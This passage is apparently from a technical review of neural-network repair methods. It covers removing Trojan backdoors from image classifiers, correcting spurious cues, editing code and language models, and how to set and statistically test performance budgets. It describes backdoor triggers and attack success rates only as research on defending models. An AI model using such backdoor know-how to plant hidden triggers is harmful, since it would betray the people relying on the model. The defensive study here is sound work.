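The next table shows the main results for Trojans triggered by the Firefox logo. It includes fine-tuned models for comparison, in which Yang and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same weights at every position in the image).

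| Repair | Clean samples | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Static edit | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Iterative repair | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
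| Iterative repair | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

The static edit achieved most of the improvement. With one clean sample on CIFAR-10, the iterative version did better on both measures and lost almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, iterative repair cut attack success by a further 1.40 percentage points, but it lost 2.28 points of accuracy, compared with 1.18 for the static edit. That difference amounts to about 550 more mistakes on a test set of 50,000 photographs. An owner who thinks an attack is unlikely might reasonably prefer the static repair.

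With 20 clean samples, the iterative version cut attack success on ImageNet to 0.12% and lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points. But Yang and colleagues don't report results for static Trojan repair with 20 samples, so the extra samples might have helped a single edit just as much.

Iterative repair showed its clearest advantage on a second trigger, a Phoenix logo. With one clean sample, a static edit cut attack success on ImageNet from 78.24% to 15.24%, while the iterative version cut it to 6.15% and kept slightly more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the static edit cut attack success from 99.79% to 4.49%, and the iterative version cut it to 0.65%.

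A repair computed from one image also carried over to other versions of the trigger. Yang and colleagues trained a model on logos of varying visibility and repaired it using a single image with the logo at 50% visibility. Attack success fell to 5.17% at that visibility and to between 6.84% and 7.91% at the other levels. When they varied the logo's position instead, attack success fell to 6.36% in the corner used for the repair and to about 9% elsewhere.

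For spurious cues, the static and iterative repairs used one clean sample for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ten for the skin photographs. In each pair of figures, accuracy without the cue comes first.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.42% / 100.00% | 81.25% / 91.66% | 61.5% / 87.5% |
| Static edit | 96.65% / 98.88% | 81.25% / 87.50% | 60.0% / 64.5% |
| Iterative repair | 94.29% / 96.15% | 81.66% / 85.83% | 61.0% / 62.5% |
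| Iterative repair, 20 samples | 94.30% / 94.42% | 81.25% / 83.33% | – |

Iterative repair always left the smaller difference. On skin lesions it cut the difference from 26 points to 1.5, compared with 4.5 for static repair. But a smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean a better model. On CIFAR-10, the statically repaired model was more accurate than the iteratively repaired one both with the cue and without it. The standard ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so the two repairs' results there differ by roughly one image.

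Removing the patch cue from the skin-lesion model lowered its accuracy on harmless lesions with a patch by 25 points and barely changed its accuracy on those without one. The model no longer relied much on the patches, but it still misclassified 39% of the harmless lesions that had none. It would probably need more training to recognise those lesions.

Waterbirds is a set of photographs in which the background tends to match the type of bird. The usual measure is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst. With ten clean samples, a static edit raised this accuracy from 62.90% to 66.84%, and iterative repair raised it to 69.18%. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case.

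It is hard to tell why any of these repairs stopped, because Yang and colleagues don't report the reason, the number of rounds or the layers chosen. On CIFAR-10, the one-sample Trojan repair ended with attack success at 1.34% and had used 0.02 points of its 3-point budget. It may have closed the gap on its own pair of images but not on all the others, or the algorithm may have discarded the next edit for exceeding the budget.

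### A budget that resets each round

The algorithm Yang and colleagues print doesn't limit the total loss, although they describe ε as an "overall budget", which suggests that it would. It measures each loss against the latest accepted model rather than the original.

Suppose the original model is 94% accurate, the budget is 3 points, and each round loses 2.

| Round | Accuracy after the edit | Loss from the latest accepted model | Loss from the original |
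|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 88% | 2 | 6 |

The printed algorithm accepts all three rounds because none loses more than 3 points by itself. Together they lose 6 points, twice the budget. If the engineer instead measures each loss against the original model, the second round fails the test and the repair returns the 92% model. Seven rounds under the printed rule could lose up to 21 points.

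The rule can also be too strict. Suppose the first edit raises accuracy from 94% to 96% and the second lowers it to 92%. The final model is only 2 points below the original, but the printed rule rejects the second edit because it lowers accuracy by 4 points.

The engineer can easily correct this by measuring the original model's accuracy once and comparing every edited model with that figure. The engineer still has to allow for sampling error, since a limited set of images gives only an estimate of the accuracy lost.

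The flaw doesn't seem to have affected the published repairs. None of the iteratively repaired models lost more than its budget compared with the original. The largest loss for a Trojan was the 2.28 points on ImageNet, and the largest for a spurious cue was 2.95 points out of 7, with the Phoenix logo. Yang and colleagues may have measured against the original in their code, or the losses may have been too small for the difference to matter.

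Yang and colleagues write that they applied the same budgets to fine-tuning, but the two ImageNet models they fine-tuned on one clean sample to remove a Trojan lost 3.10 and 3.50 points. They may have checked the budget on different images from those they used for the final results.

### A better layer or a repeated choice

These results don't settle whether it helps to measure the model again and choose a new layer after each edit. Yang and colleagues introduce static repair as a single edit to the layer with the highest score, but the static version in the experiments always edits the last layer. The iterative version can therefore choose a better layer at the start, as well as choose again after each edit and make more edits in total.

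| Choice of layer | One edit | Several edits, with measurements in between |
|---|---|---|
| Always the last layer | Static result | No result |
| Highest score on the original model | No result | No result |
| Highest score before each edit | Same as the row above | Iterative result |

The missing control, in the middle row, uses the score to choose a layer once, then keeps editing that layer and measuring the model under the same budget. If this cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to about 1.34%, choosing again would add little. If it did clearly worse, that would be evidence that choosing again helps and that the first edit had made the original choice out of date. A single edit to the same layer would show how much of the advantage comes from the first choice alone.

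The choice of which layer to edit first may matter a lot. When Yang and colleagues edited the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, the results varied widely, and the best layer depended on the dataset and the fault. In some tests, the iterative version may have made only one edit, which would make it a static repair of a better layer.

The static edits left some of the fault in place, with attack success between 2.57% and 15.24%. None of the reported tests shows a static repair becoming less effective over time, but Yang and colleagues didn't follow the repaired models through further training or use.

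Santurkar and colleagues had already used a fairer static baseline than always editing the last layer, though Yang and colleagues cite them as an example of that approach. In large-scale tests, Santurkar and colleagues chose among three or four layers by trying them on validation images. They rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%, and found that the exact limit made little difference. Each edit took just over a minute. For a small classifier, an engineer could therefore edit several layers separately, starting from the original model each time, and keep the best result that stays within the budget.

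## Choosing what to recompute in each round

A repair loop may use each new measurement of the model to recompute only the size of the next edit, to choose a new location as well, or to diagnose the fault again.

| What the loop recomputes | Typical extra work in each round |
|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Forward passes on the failing inputs and a small calculation |
| Location and size | The same, often with a backward pass, which computes gradients |
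| Diagnosis, location and size | A new search for faults by a person or an AI agent, sometimes with dozens of test runs |

The methods differ mainly in how often they choose where to repair the model. IRepair chooses a new location at every step, while ASTRA chooses once and keeps that location.

### A new location at every step

Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, trained three older language models to write less toxic text. Their data paired a toxic with a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. The method takes many small training steps, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to a rank-one edit, but each step changes only one block of the model (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it). A step works like this:

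1. Take a small batch of toxic continuations and compute L, the average of −log p over their tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token.
2. Score every block by the length of its gradient, √(sum of (∂L/∂w)²), where the sum runs over the block's weights w.
3. Select the block with the highest score and freeze the others.
4. Train that block on the matching non-toxic continuations.

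If a block had only two weights, with gradients of 3 and 4, its score would be 5. A high score means that the likelihood of the toxic text is sensitive to small changes in the block. It doesn't prove that the toxicity comes from that block.

To protect general performance, one version of IRepair adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = 0.5 × (−log p on non-toxic text) + KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they are the same. Imtiaz and colleagues computed it on about 15,000 texts that each model had generated before the repair, leaving out the toxic ones. A large enough improvement in the first term can outweigh the penalty, so the penalty is not a performance budget.

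They tested the models on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text and used a standard classifier to score the answers from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also trained a fixed block, the one that scored highest over 2,000 toxic examples.

| Model | Before repair | Fixed block | Changing block | Fixed block with penalty | Changing block with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 812M weights | 41.53 | 45.53 | 7.74 | 39.04 | 5.11 |
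| GPT-2, 1.61B weights | 48.22 | 37.36 | 10.67 | 4.32 | 4.68 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B weights | 40.89 | 39.71 | 5.69 | 40.57 | 4.94 |
| Average | 43.55 | 40.87 | 8.03 | 27.98 | 4.91 |

The changing block won five of the six comparisons, mostly by a wide margin, and lost little general performance. With the penalty, average perplexity rose from 17.13 to 19.01, compared with 18.85 for the fixed block. DPO, a common method that trains the whole model to prefer one answer over another, left toxicity at 16.7 and perplexity at 20.6.

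But the comparison also changes how many blocks can be trained, since the fixed version could train only one and the changing version could train many. Imtiaz and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the block again during training: several blocks contribute to the fault, different batches involve different blocks, and the worst block may change as training proceeds. Only the last reason is model shift, and the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other two.

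Imtiaz and colleagues don't use model shift to explain the one exception either. In the larger GPT-2, the top block scored about 28% higher than the runner-up, compared with 8% and 6.5% in the other models, so they suggest that repairing one block was enough. This can't fully explain the exception, because the fixed block did badly in the same model without the penalty. The versions of IRepair with the penalty used a learning rate (the size of each training step) two and a half times as high, which may have mattered. The researchers don't list a separately tuned rate for the fixed block, and they ran everything with a single random seed.

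Another version always trained the block with the lowest score. It could also move between blocks, but toxicity stayed above 41 on average, so moving between blocks is not enough without a useful score.

Choosing again in each round is practical for models of this size. Without the penalty, IRepair needed about 40% more arithmetic per token than ordinary further training, mainly because scoring requires an extra pass. With the penalty, a whole repair took between 20 and 46 minutes on one graphics processor.

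*AdaGradSelect* (2025) describes a way to save some of that work when fine-tuning small language models. The method uses gradients to choose blocks during part of the first pass through the data, then chooses based on how often it previously picked each block. That should work well if the blocks that mattered early still matter later, but it would miss a late change in which blocks matter.

### One set of neurons, up to ten corrections

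ASTRA is the method Gu and colleagues used to repair code models that call outdated library functions. It repairs one programming task at a time, using a description of the new interface and a correct solution:

1. Show the model the task in four wordings, feed it the correct solution token by token, and record how far the score of each right token leads that of its strongest rival.
2. Count every token with a lead below five as failing. Its deficit is the amount by which it falls short.
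3. In the first round only, choose the neurons to change.
4. Compute all the corrections together, apply them, and start again. Stop when no token fails or after ten rounds.

For example, if the right token scores 12 and its rival 10, the lead is 2 and the deficit is 3. The right token is about 148 times as probable as its rival at a lead of 5, and 2.7 times as probable at a lead of 1.

The corrections solve a system of linear equations:

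Aλ = γ

Here γ lists the deficits and λ the sizes of the corrections. Each entry of A gives how much a correction for one token changes the lead of another. In the earlier example of two interfering outputs, A would have ones on its diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere. Each neuron changes in proportion to how active it is on the failing tokens, but less if it is also active on unrelated prompts. This protects other behaviour much as C does in the rank-one formula.

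ASTRA may change 16 neurons for each token of the solution. It spreads them over the highest-scoring quarter of the layers and changes at most 4% of the neurons in each layer. A 100-token solution in a 32-layer model would involve 1,600 neurons, 200 in each of eight layers.

Gu and colleagues choose the neurons only once because choosing again as the ranking shifts would exceed the limit on how many neurons the repair changes. If each of the nine later rounds replaced 5% to 9% of the list, as the first did, the repair would change about 45% to 80% more neurons than planned.

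Models repaired with ASTRA solved 66.7% of tasks on average, compared with 48.4% for STAR, the best rival method overall, and 20.1% without repair. A repair took 2.7 seconds, about half as long as with STAR. The next table compares ASTRA with the best rival method in each case.

| Model | Tasks | Unrepaired | Best rival | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | Python | 7.4% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
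| MiniCPM5-1B | Rust | 6.2% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenCoder-8B | Python | 17.4% | 39.7% | 61.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B | Rust | 37.1% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| OxCoder-9B | Python | 20.3% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| OxCoder-9B | Rust | 32.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

To see which parts of the method mattered, Gu and colleagues changed one at a time on a third of the tasks.

| Change to ASTRA | Loss in tasks solved (percentage points) |
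|---|---|
| Correct the failing tokens one after another | 34.2 |
| Require a lead of one instead of five | 31.4 |
| Use one wording of the task | 6.5 |
| Use two wordings and half as many neurons | 4.4 |

Gu and colleagues don't say how many rounds the one-by-one version ran. They describe each version as changing a single component, which suggests that the one-by-one version also ran for up to ten rounds. If it made only a single pass, some of the 34.2 points would be due to stopping early, since alternating corrections approach the joint solution gradually.

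The safety margin matters so much because a narrow lead during the repair can disappear in the test. During the repair, the model always sees the correct solution up to the current token, but in the test it has to write the whole program itself from a different prompt.

The initial choice of neurons also mattered. When Gu and colleagues kept the same solver but ranked neurons with either of two gradient-based scores, the share of tasks solved was 8.1 and 11.0 percentage points lower. They did not test a version that chooses the neurons again, or one that stops after the first round. The results are therefore good evidence for solving jointly with a wide margin, but provide little evidence of how much the later rounds add.

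To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired each model for one ordinary programming problem at a time and tested it on 32 others. They used BLEU, which measures how closely the model's code matches a reference solution. BLEU fell by 0.14% on OpenCoder-8B, 2.03% on OxCoder-9B and 4.11% on MiniCPM5-1B. On MiniCPM5-1B, two rival methods, STAR and AlphaEdit, lowered it by 1.66% and 10.77% respectively. One likely reason for the larger drop on this small model is that the same number of neurons is a larger share of it. The library repairs changed 0.76% to 0.95% of its feed-forward neurons, compared with 0.22% to 0.52% in the larger models.

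### The same shift, opposite conclusions

Imtiaz et al. and Gu et al. both observe that an edit changes which parts of the model rank highest. Imtiaz et al. conclude that a repair loop should follow the new ranking, while Gu et al. conclude that it should keep the old one. Each conclusion could be right for the method that group used.

IRepair trains one block at a time, so if a different block now ranks highest, the previous selection is entirely out of date. ASTRA changes hundreds of neurons or more, and most of them would still be selected after a round. It also doesn't need the highest-ranked neurons, since many different sets can satisfy its equations.

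The methods also constrain edits differently. IRepair can penalise changes in the model's output, but it doesn't limit how many blocks it trains over a whole repair. ASTRA has a limit on neurons, and every new location counts towards it.

To test whether choosing again helps, researchers would have to compare two versions that change the same amount of the model. With ASTRA, they could choose half the neurons in the first round and half in the second. One version would take the second half from the original ranking, and the other from a new ranking of the edited model. If both used the same solver, number of neurons and number of rounds, any clear difference in tasks solved would come from ranking the neurons again.

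IRepair lacks a control that picks the block for each batch by scoring a frozen copy of the original model. The version of IRepair with the KL penalty already keeps such a copy. In the control, the block would still change from batch to batch, but not in response to training. If the control did as well as IRepair, the benefit would come from spreading the repair over several blocks. If it did clearly worse while training about as many blocks, that would be good evidence that updating the choice of block as the model changes matters.

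Either experiment should also include random choices. An earlier version of *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) concluded that a diagnostic score selects the right layers of an image classifier to repair. When a later test tried all 35 ways of choosing three of the seven groups of layers, the recommended choice came 11th, so a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The score was still somewhat useful, because combinations that included its top-ranked layer corrected an average of 6.2 more errors than they introduced, while the others introduced an average of 1.4 more than they corrected.

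### Diagnosing the fault again

A loop that recomputes only the location and size of an edit keeps working on the fault it started with. If the diagnosis was wrong, or there is a second fault, more rounds won't help.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, proposed a loop that looks for spurious cues again after every correction. They look for unusual groups among the model's attributions, or inspect the images that most strongly activate a suspicious feature. After finding a cue, they retrain part of the model with a penalty for relying on it. They demonstrated the loop on a classifier of skin photographs that relied on skin markings, band-aids and rulers. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell on each cue.

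| Cues corrected so far | Skin markings | Band-aids | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% |
| Skin markings | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Skin markings and band-aids | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| All three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The first correction also reduced reliance on band-aids, probably because the model detects the two cues with overlapping features. Pahde and colleagues kept the earlier penalties in place so that the model wouldn't relearn old cues, but the share for skin markings still rose slightly when they corrected the rulers.

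They found no new biases, which is reassuring but not a strong test, because they retrained only the last layer. They warn that retraining more of the model might introduce new biases. They had also identified all three cues before the first correction, so the demonstration doesn't show that a later search finds something the first one missed.

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the diagnosis matters. The researchers damaged vision models with errors that can occur when engineers move a model to a new system, such as reversing the colour channels or storing weights in the wrong order. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had to find and undo the damage using at most 50 calls to the model. The repair succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs where the agent's diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong.

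In models with two faults, the agent tended to stop after repairing the larger one because the remaining loss looked like noise. Li, Cai and colleagues tested three types of model this way, and on two of them none of 12 runs found a flipped filter hidden behind a scrambled layer. Repeating the search does not guarantee a repair, since their script that searched for faults up to three times failed on all three models it tried with this pair of faults. The script accepted a correction only if it raised the score by at least one point, so it could not fix a fault that lowered the score by less than that.

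### Repairing robots by trial and revision

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues) showed that a language model can repair another network by reading and rewriting its weights, without gradients. Several groups soon tried this on robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These repairs often took several attempts.

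In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) worked on a simulated robot that often struck beside a block with its hammer and then froze. An AI agent rewired two almost unused neurons to respond to a miss by moving the hammer towards the block. The first three attempts barely changed the robot's movements or caused new misses. The fourth raised success from 56.5% to 70.5% on 200 new scenes. Reversing the direction of the edit removed the gain, so the improvement came from the intended correction.

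Coelho and Solowjow made five such repairs for different tasks, and three clearly worked. They made four attempts at the hammer task, revising the edit but apparently keeping the same diagnosis of a missed strike. They don't say whether each attempt started from the original weights. If it did, the attempts were alternative static repairs, and model shift could not build up between them.

A fault can also be hard to diagnose because a symptom looks like its cause. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) describe a robot whose gripper opened and closed repeatedly in most failed attempts. The gripper switched no more often per step in failed attempts than in successful ones, but failed attempts lasted longer, so the switching was easy to mistake for the cause of the failures. In all three sessions on this problem, the AI agent decided not to submit an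 edit.

The agent did better with unfamiliar wording. It changed how the policy represents words such as "cooker", and all three sessions produced a repair that held up. The best repair raised success on 765 new instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%, correcting 48 failures and causing four new ones. In the 13 sessions on other problems, the agent withdrew its edit 12 times, and the one edit it kept brought no significant gain.

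A good diagnosis can also indicate where to edit. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, studied a policy that was told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, but dropped the cube on the way. They replayed 21 of these mistakes with different wordings. Renaming the cube fixed none of them, while moving "in the bowl" next to the mention of the cube fixed at least 18, so the policy was misinterpreting the instruction. They then wrote the effect of the clearer wording into the weights. Editing the part that processes the instruction raised success from 5 to 55 of 64 attempts. The same method achieved only 20 successes in the part that plans movements and none in the final output layer.

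Once the diagnosis is known, calculating the edit may be faster than searching for it. Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is unrelated to the ASTRA method, repair a small language model that kept repeating itself. Barry (2026) reports in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the agent spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints, and got the same result in a few minutes while changing an eighth as many weights. However, he had the agent's edit to start from, so the comparison leaves out most of the time needed for the diagnosis.

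None of these groups compared making a new diagnosis in each round with keeping the first one. With robots, such a comparison would need many trials. When Abbas and Seraj reran a policy from the same starting scenes without changing its weights, about a third of the outcomes changed. A loop that keeps the best of several attempts could therefore easily select a lucky one. Coelho and Solowjow guarded against this by finalizing each edit before testing it on new scenes. Their hammer edit corrected 41 scenes and broke 13, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

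## Setting the budget and measuring what is lost

A performance budget of 3 points means little until the engineer has decided which abilities it covers, which model to use as the baseline, whether the limit applies to each round or to the whole repair, whether it applies to the average loss or to the loss of the worst-affected group, and which data to reserve for a final test.

### Choices before the first edit

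A budget protects only what the engineer measures, which is usually overall accuracy. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues found in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks* (2023) that edits also tend to reduce general robustness, a model's ability to cope with disturbed inputs. Edits that changed less of the model preserved robustness best.

Repairing the skin-lesion model has to remove the advantage it got from the coloured patches. That loss should not count against the budget, so the engineer should measure losses on images without the patches.

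The natural baseline is the model as it was before the first edit. The engineer has to test both models under the same conditions, because a change in the test can affect the score more than the edit does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a language model can also answer differently on different hardware, or when a server groups the same question with others. Running the unedited model twice shows how many answers change without any edit.

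The owner of a model usually cares about the total loss, but Yang and colleagues' published algorithm does not limit it. A check in each round is still a useful addition to a limit on the total, since it shows which edit caused the loss.

Average accuracy can hide severe damage to one group. When Yang and colleagues used P-ClArC to suppress a spurious cue in CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell from 94.00% to 88.29%, which is within the 7-point budget they set for their own repairs of such cues. But the repair also cut accuracy on ordinary images of the affected class to 16.9%. In ImageNet, each of the 1,000 classes has little effect on the average, so overall accuracy fell by only 2.2 points even though accuracy on the affected class fell from 81.25% to 8.32%. A second limit, on the loss in any one class, would have ruled out both repairs.

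Finally, the engineer has to keep some labelled data out of the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which compares 16 repair methods, points out that some earlier studies used part of the test data for the repair itself. The 2025 study instead divided each dataset into four parts. For CIFAR-10, these were 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for the repair, 5,000 for choosing among repaired models and 5,000 for the final test.

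### Repaired and broken samples

Even within one class, a change in accuracy gives only the difference between the number of samples the repair fixed and the number it broke. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues sort test samples by whether the model was right before and after the repair. Here are their four categories for an invented example in which the original model got 900 of 1,000 test samples right.

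| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 870 not broken | 30 broken |
| Wrong before | 20 repaired | 80 not repaired |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. An edit that broke 100 items and repaired 90 would show the same loss of one point.

Gains and losses on individual items often cancel out in overall accuracy. Singh compared language models with compressed versions that store weights less precisely to save memory. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

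Broken samples matter most to people who have learned when to trust a model. You et al. give the example of a doctor who knows the old model's weaknesses but may not notice a new weakness.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues at Fujitsu, 2025) found that customers ask either that overall accuracy not fall or, more strictly, that no sample of the class under repair go from right to wrong. The team tried to meet both requirements on a classifier of car images, using a simplified version of *NeuRecover* (2022), which searches for new values of a few suspect weights while trying to keep correct predictions correct.

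They ran each of 66 settings ten times. For partly hidden cars, they met only the looser requirement. For front and rear views, they met both, but accuracy improved only slightly. When they allowed no broken samples in the training or test data, the search repaired very few images, sometimes one or none.

The way a budget is written into a search may affect how many samples the repair breaks. Nakagawa and colleagues found that doubling the number of correct samples the search had to protect, from 500 to 1,000, led to more broken samples. They suggest this was because the search scored the share of samples preserved, so each broken sample lowered the score by half as much.

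A limit of zero broken samples may also be stricter than what retraining achieves. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) reports an average regression rate of 1.53% on small image datasets when only the random seed changed between the old and new models. A method designed to avoid regressions cut the rate to 0.69%.

Simple statistical models can predict fairly well which samples a repair will break. Ishimoto and colleagues repaired three image classifiers with Arachne and trained such models to predict the outcome, mainly from how sure the original classifier was. Given one sample that broke and one that did not, the models ranked the two correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 77% for one sample that was repaired and one that was not. Samples on which the classifier was unsure tended to break, and confident mistakes tended to stay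 wrong. However, the study covers only one repair method, and Arachne had used the same test images to compute its repairs, so the predictions may be less accurate for new images.

### Sixteen methods on five datasets

You et al. compared methods that adjust the whole model, usually by further training, with methods that change chosen layers or neurons. The last two columns show the share of the model's mistakes that each method repaired and the share of all test images that the model got right before the repair but wrong after it.

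| What the method changes | Relative change in accuracy | Mistakes repaired | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The whole-model methods have the highest average, +0.17%, but these averages seem to leave out repairs that lowered accuracy by more than 10%, for which the study reports no scores. Five of the 30 attempts with whole-model methods had losses that large, and none of the attempts with the other methods did. Counting each of the five as a loss of exactly 10% would lower the whole-model average to about −1.5%, the worst of the three.

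Accuracy can stay the same while a repair breaks many correct predictions. Editable Training, one of the methods, repaired 36.5% of the mistakes of a classifier trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with some of the colour removed. The classifier had been wrong on 34.5% of the test images, so the method corrected about 12.6% of the test set. It also broke about 12.4% of the test set, so accuracy stayed at about 65.5% even though roughly a quarter of the predictions had changed between right and wrong. The repair would have met a budget based on accuracy alone.

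HUDD, which retrains a model on representative failures, produced some of the largest gains in accuracy but made models easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. Most methods had little effect on fairness, which the study measures as the difference in error rates between groups. But on a set of face photographs, one method narrowed the difference between racial groups by 34% and another widened it by 44%.

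No method was among the best on every measure. In just 11 of 63 cases, a method repaired more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of those cases involved whole-model methods. Repairs also worked less well on larger models. On ImageNet, Arachne repaired only 0.34% of the mistakes.

The study covers ordinary misclassifications, not Trojans. Repairing a Trojan may well sacrifice less performance, because a Trojan has a single, well-defined cause to remove.

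### A 1-point budget on 1,000 items

Suppose the budget is 1 point, and an edit breaks 30 of 1,000 test items and repairs 20. The measured loss is exactly 1 point. But the engineer wants to know the loss on all the inputs the model may receive, and a different 1,000 items would give a different figure. The standard error estimates how much such figures typically vary. With b broken items, c repaired ones and N items in total, it is

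√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(50 − 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 points. The rule "accept the edit if the measured loss is at most 1 point" will therefore often give the wrong result. If the edit changes the outcome on 5% of items, as here, one with a true loss of 1.5 points will pass about a quarter of the time. One with a true loss of only half a point will fail more than a fifth of the time.

This calculation is paired, meaning that it compares the two models item by item. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of items would give a standard error of 1.4 points, almost twice as large. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided version of the paired test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores the 950 items on which the models agree. If the edit were equally likely to break or repair each of the other 50, it would break 30 or more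 of them about 10% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is not enough evidence that the edit did any harm.

It is not evidence that the loss is within the budget either. Singh stresses that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the difference is small, since a short enough test will detect nothing. To enforce the budget, the engineer can require the upper end of a confidence interval for the loss to lie below 1 point. In the example, the one-sided 95% limit is 1 + 1.645 × 0.7, or about 2.2 points. With 50 changed items out of 1,000, an edited model would pass only if it scored slightly higher than the original.

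The remedy is a larger test. If d is the share of items on which the two models differ and m is the budget, Singh gives the number of items as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

This gives an edit with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. Singh's full procedure also rules out a gain larger than m, which a budget doesn't require. With d at 5%, a 1-point budget takes about 3,100 items and a 3-point budget about 340. If the edit changes only 1% of outcomes, the 1-point budget takes about 620. With d at 5%, an edit with a true loss of half a point would need about 12,400 items to have the same chance of passing the 1-point budget, because it is only half a point from the limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends working out the number of questions in advance, and gives a formula for the number needed to detect a difference between two language models.

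The engineer can save some of this work by testing only the items that are likely to change. Kübler and colleagues found that they could drop almost half the questions in MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, and still keep most of those that changed. For classifiers, the predictions of Ishimoto and colleagues could be used in the same way. The engineer still has to divide the net number of broken items by the size of the full set, because dividing by the number tested would overstate the loss.

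Limits for individual groups need even more data. If the 1,000 items fall into ten equal classes, the standard error for each class is about 2.2 points. The worst class would typically show a loss of around 3 points even if the edit had harmed none of them. With so few items, a class limit can detect a collapse like the one P-ClArC caused, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

### Testing on the same items every round

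A loop that tests every edit on the same items gives harmful edits repeated chances to pass by luck. Suppose an engineer tries ten edits, each with a true loss of 1.5 points and a one-in-four chance of passing. At least one would pass 94% of the time if the outcomes were independent, but in practice the figure would be lower because similar edits tend to break the same items.

Choosing the best of several edits also makes its score too optimistic. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 50 models that are all 86% accurate. If someone tests them on 200 items and their errors are independent, the expected top score is 91.2%.

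In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two effects from a third, which arises when earlier results on the test items influence later edits. An engineer who looks at the broken items and designs the next edit to fix them is fitting the model to the test. Yang and colleagues' loop largely avoids this, because it uses the ordinary images only to decide whether to keep each edit. But it keeps an edit only if the measured loss is small, so the measured losses of accepted edits will on average be lower than their true losses.

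To correct for all three effects, Sun and colleagues propose a procedure called REUSE. It compares each new version of a system with the current one using a paired test, and whoever designs the next version learns only whether the last one was accepted. This limits the number of possible histories, and REUSE divides a fixed probability of error among them. If that probability is 5% and there is one candidate per round, the first comparison gets 1.25%. The fifth gets less than 0.006% if the first four candidates were all accepted. Later edits therefore need much stronger evidence or many more test items.

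REUSE accepted no false improvements in an experiment with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules were false improvements. The final systems were within 0.04 points of the best. REUSE tests whether a change is an improvement, so a repair loop would need a version that tests whether the loss is below a limit.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much test-set reuse matters in practice. In each run, they trained 30 models with different settings, then chose one by its score on the test set and one by its score on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, both choices led to the same test score 48% of the time, nearly always because they picked the same model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset in their main results, the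 average advantage of choosing on the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Fregonara and colleagues also found that rankings of models hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone comparing methods. But a budget is a fixed limit, and an error of half a point can change whether an edit meets it.

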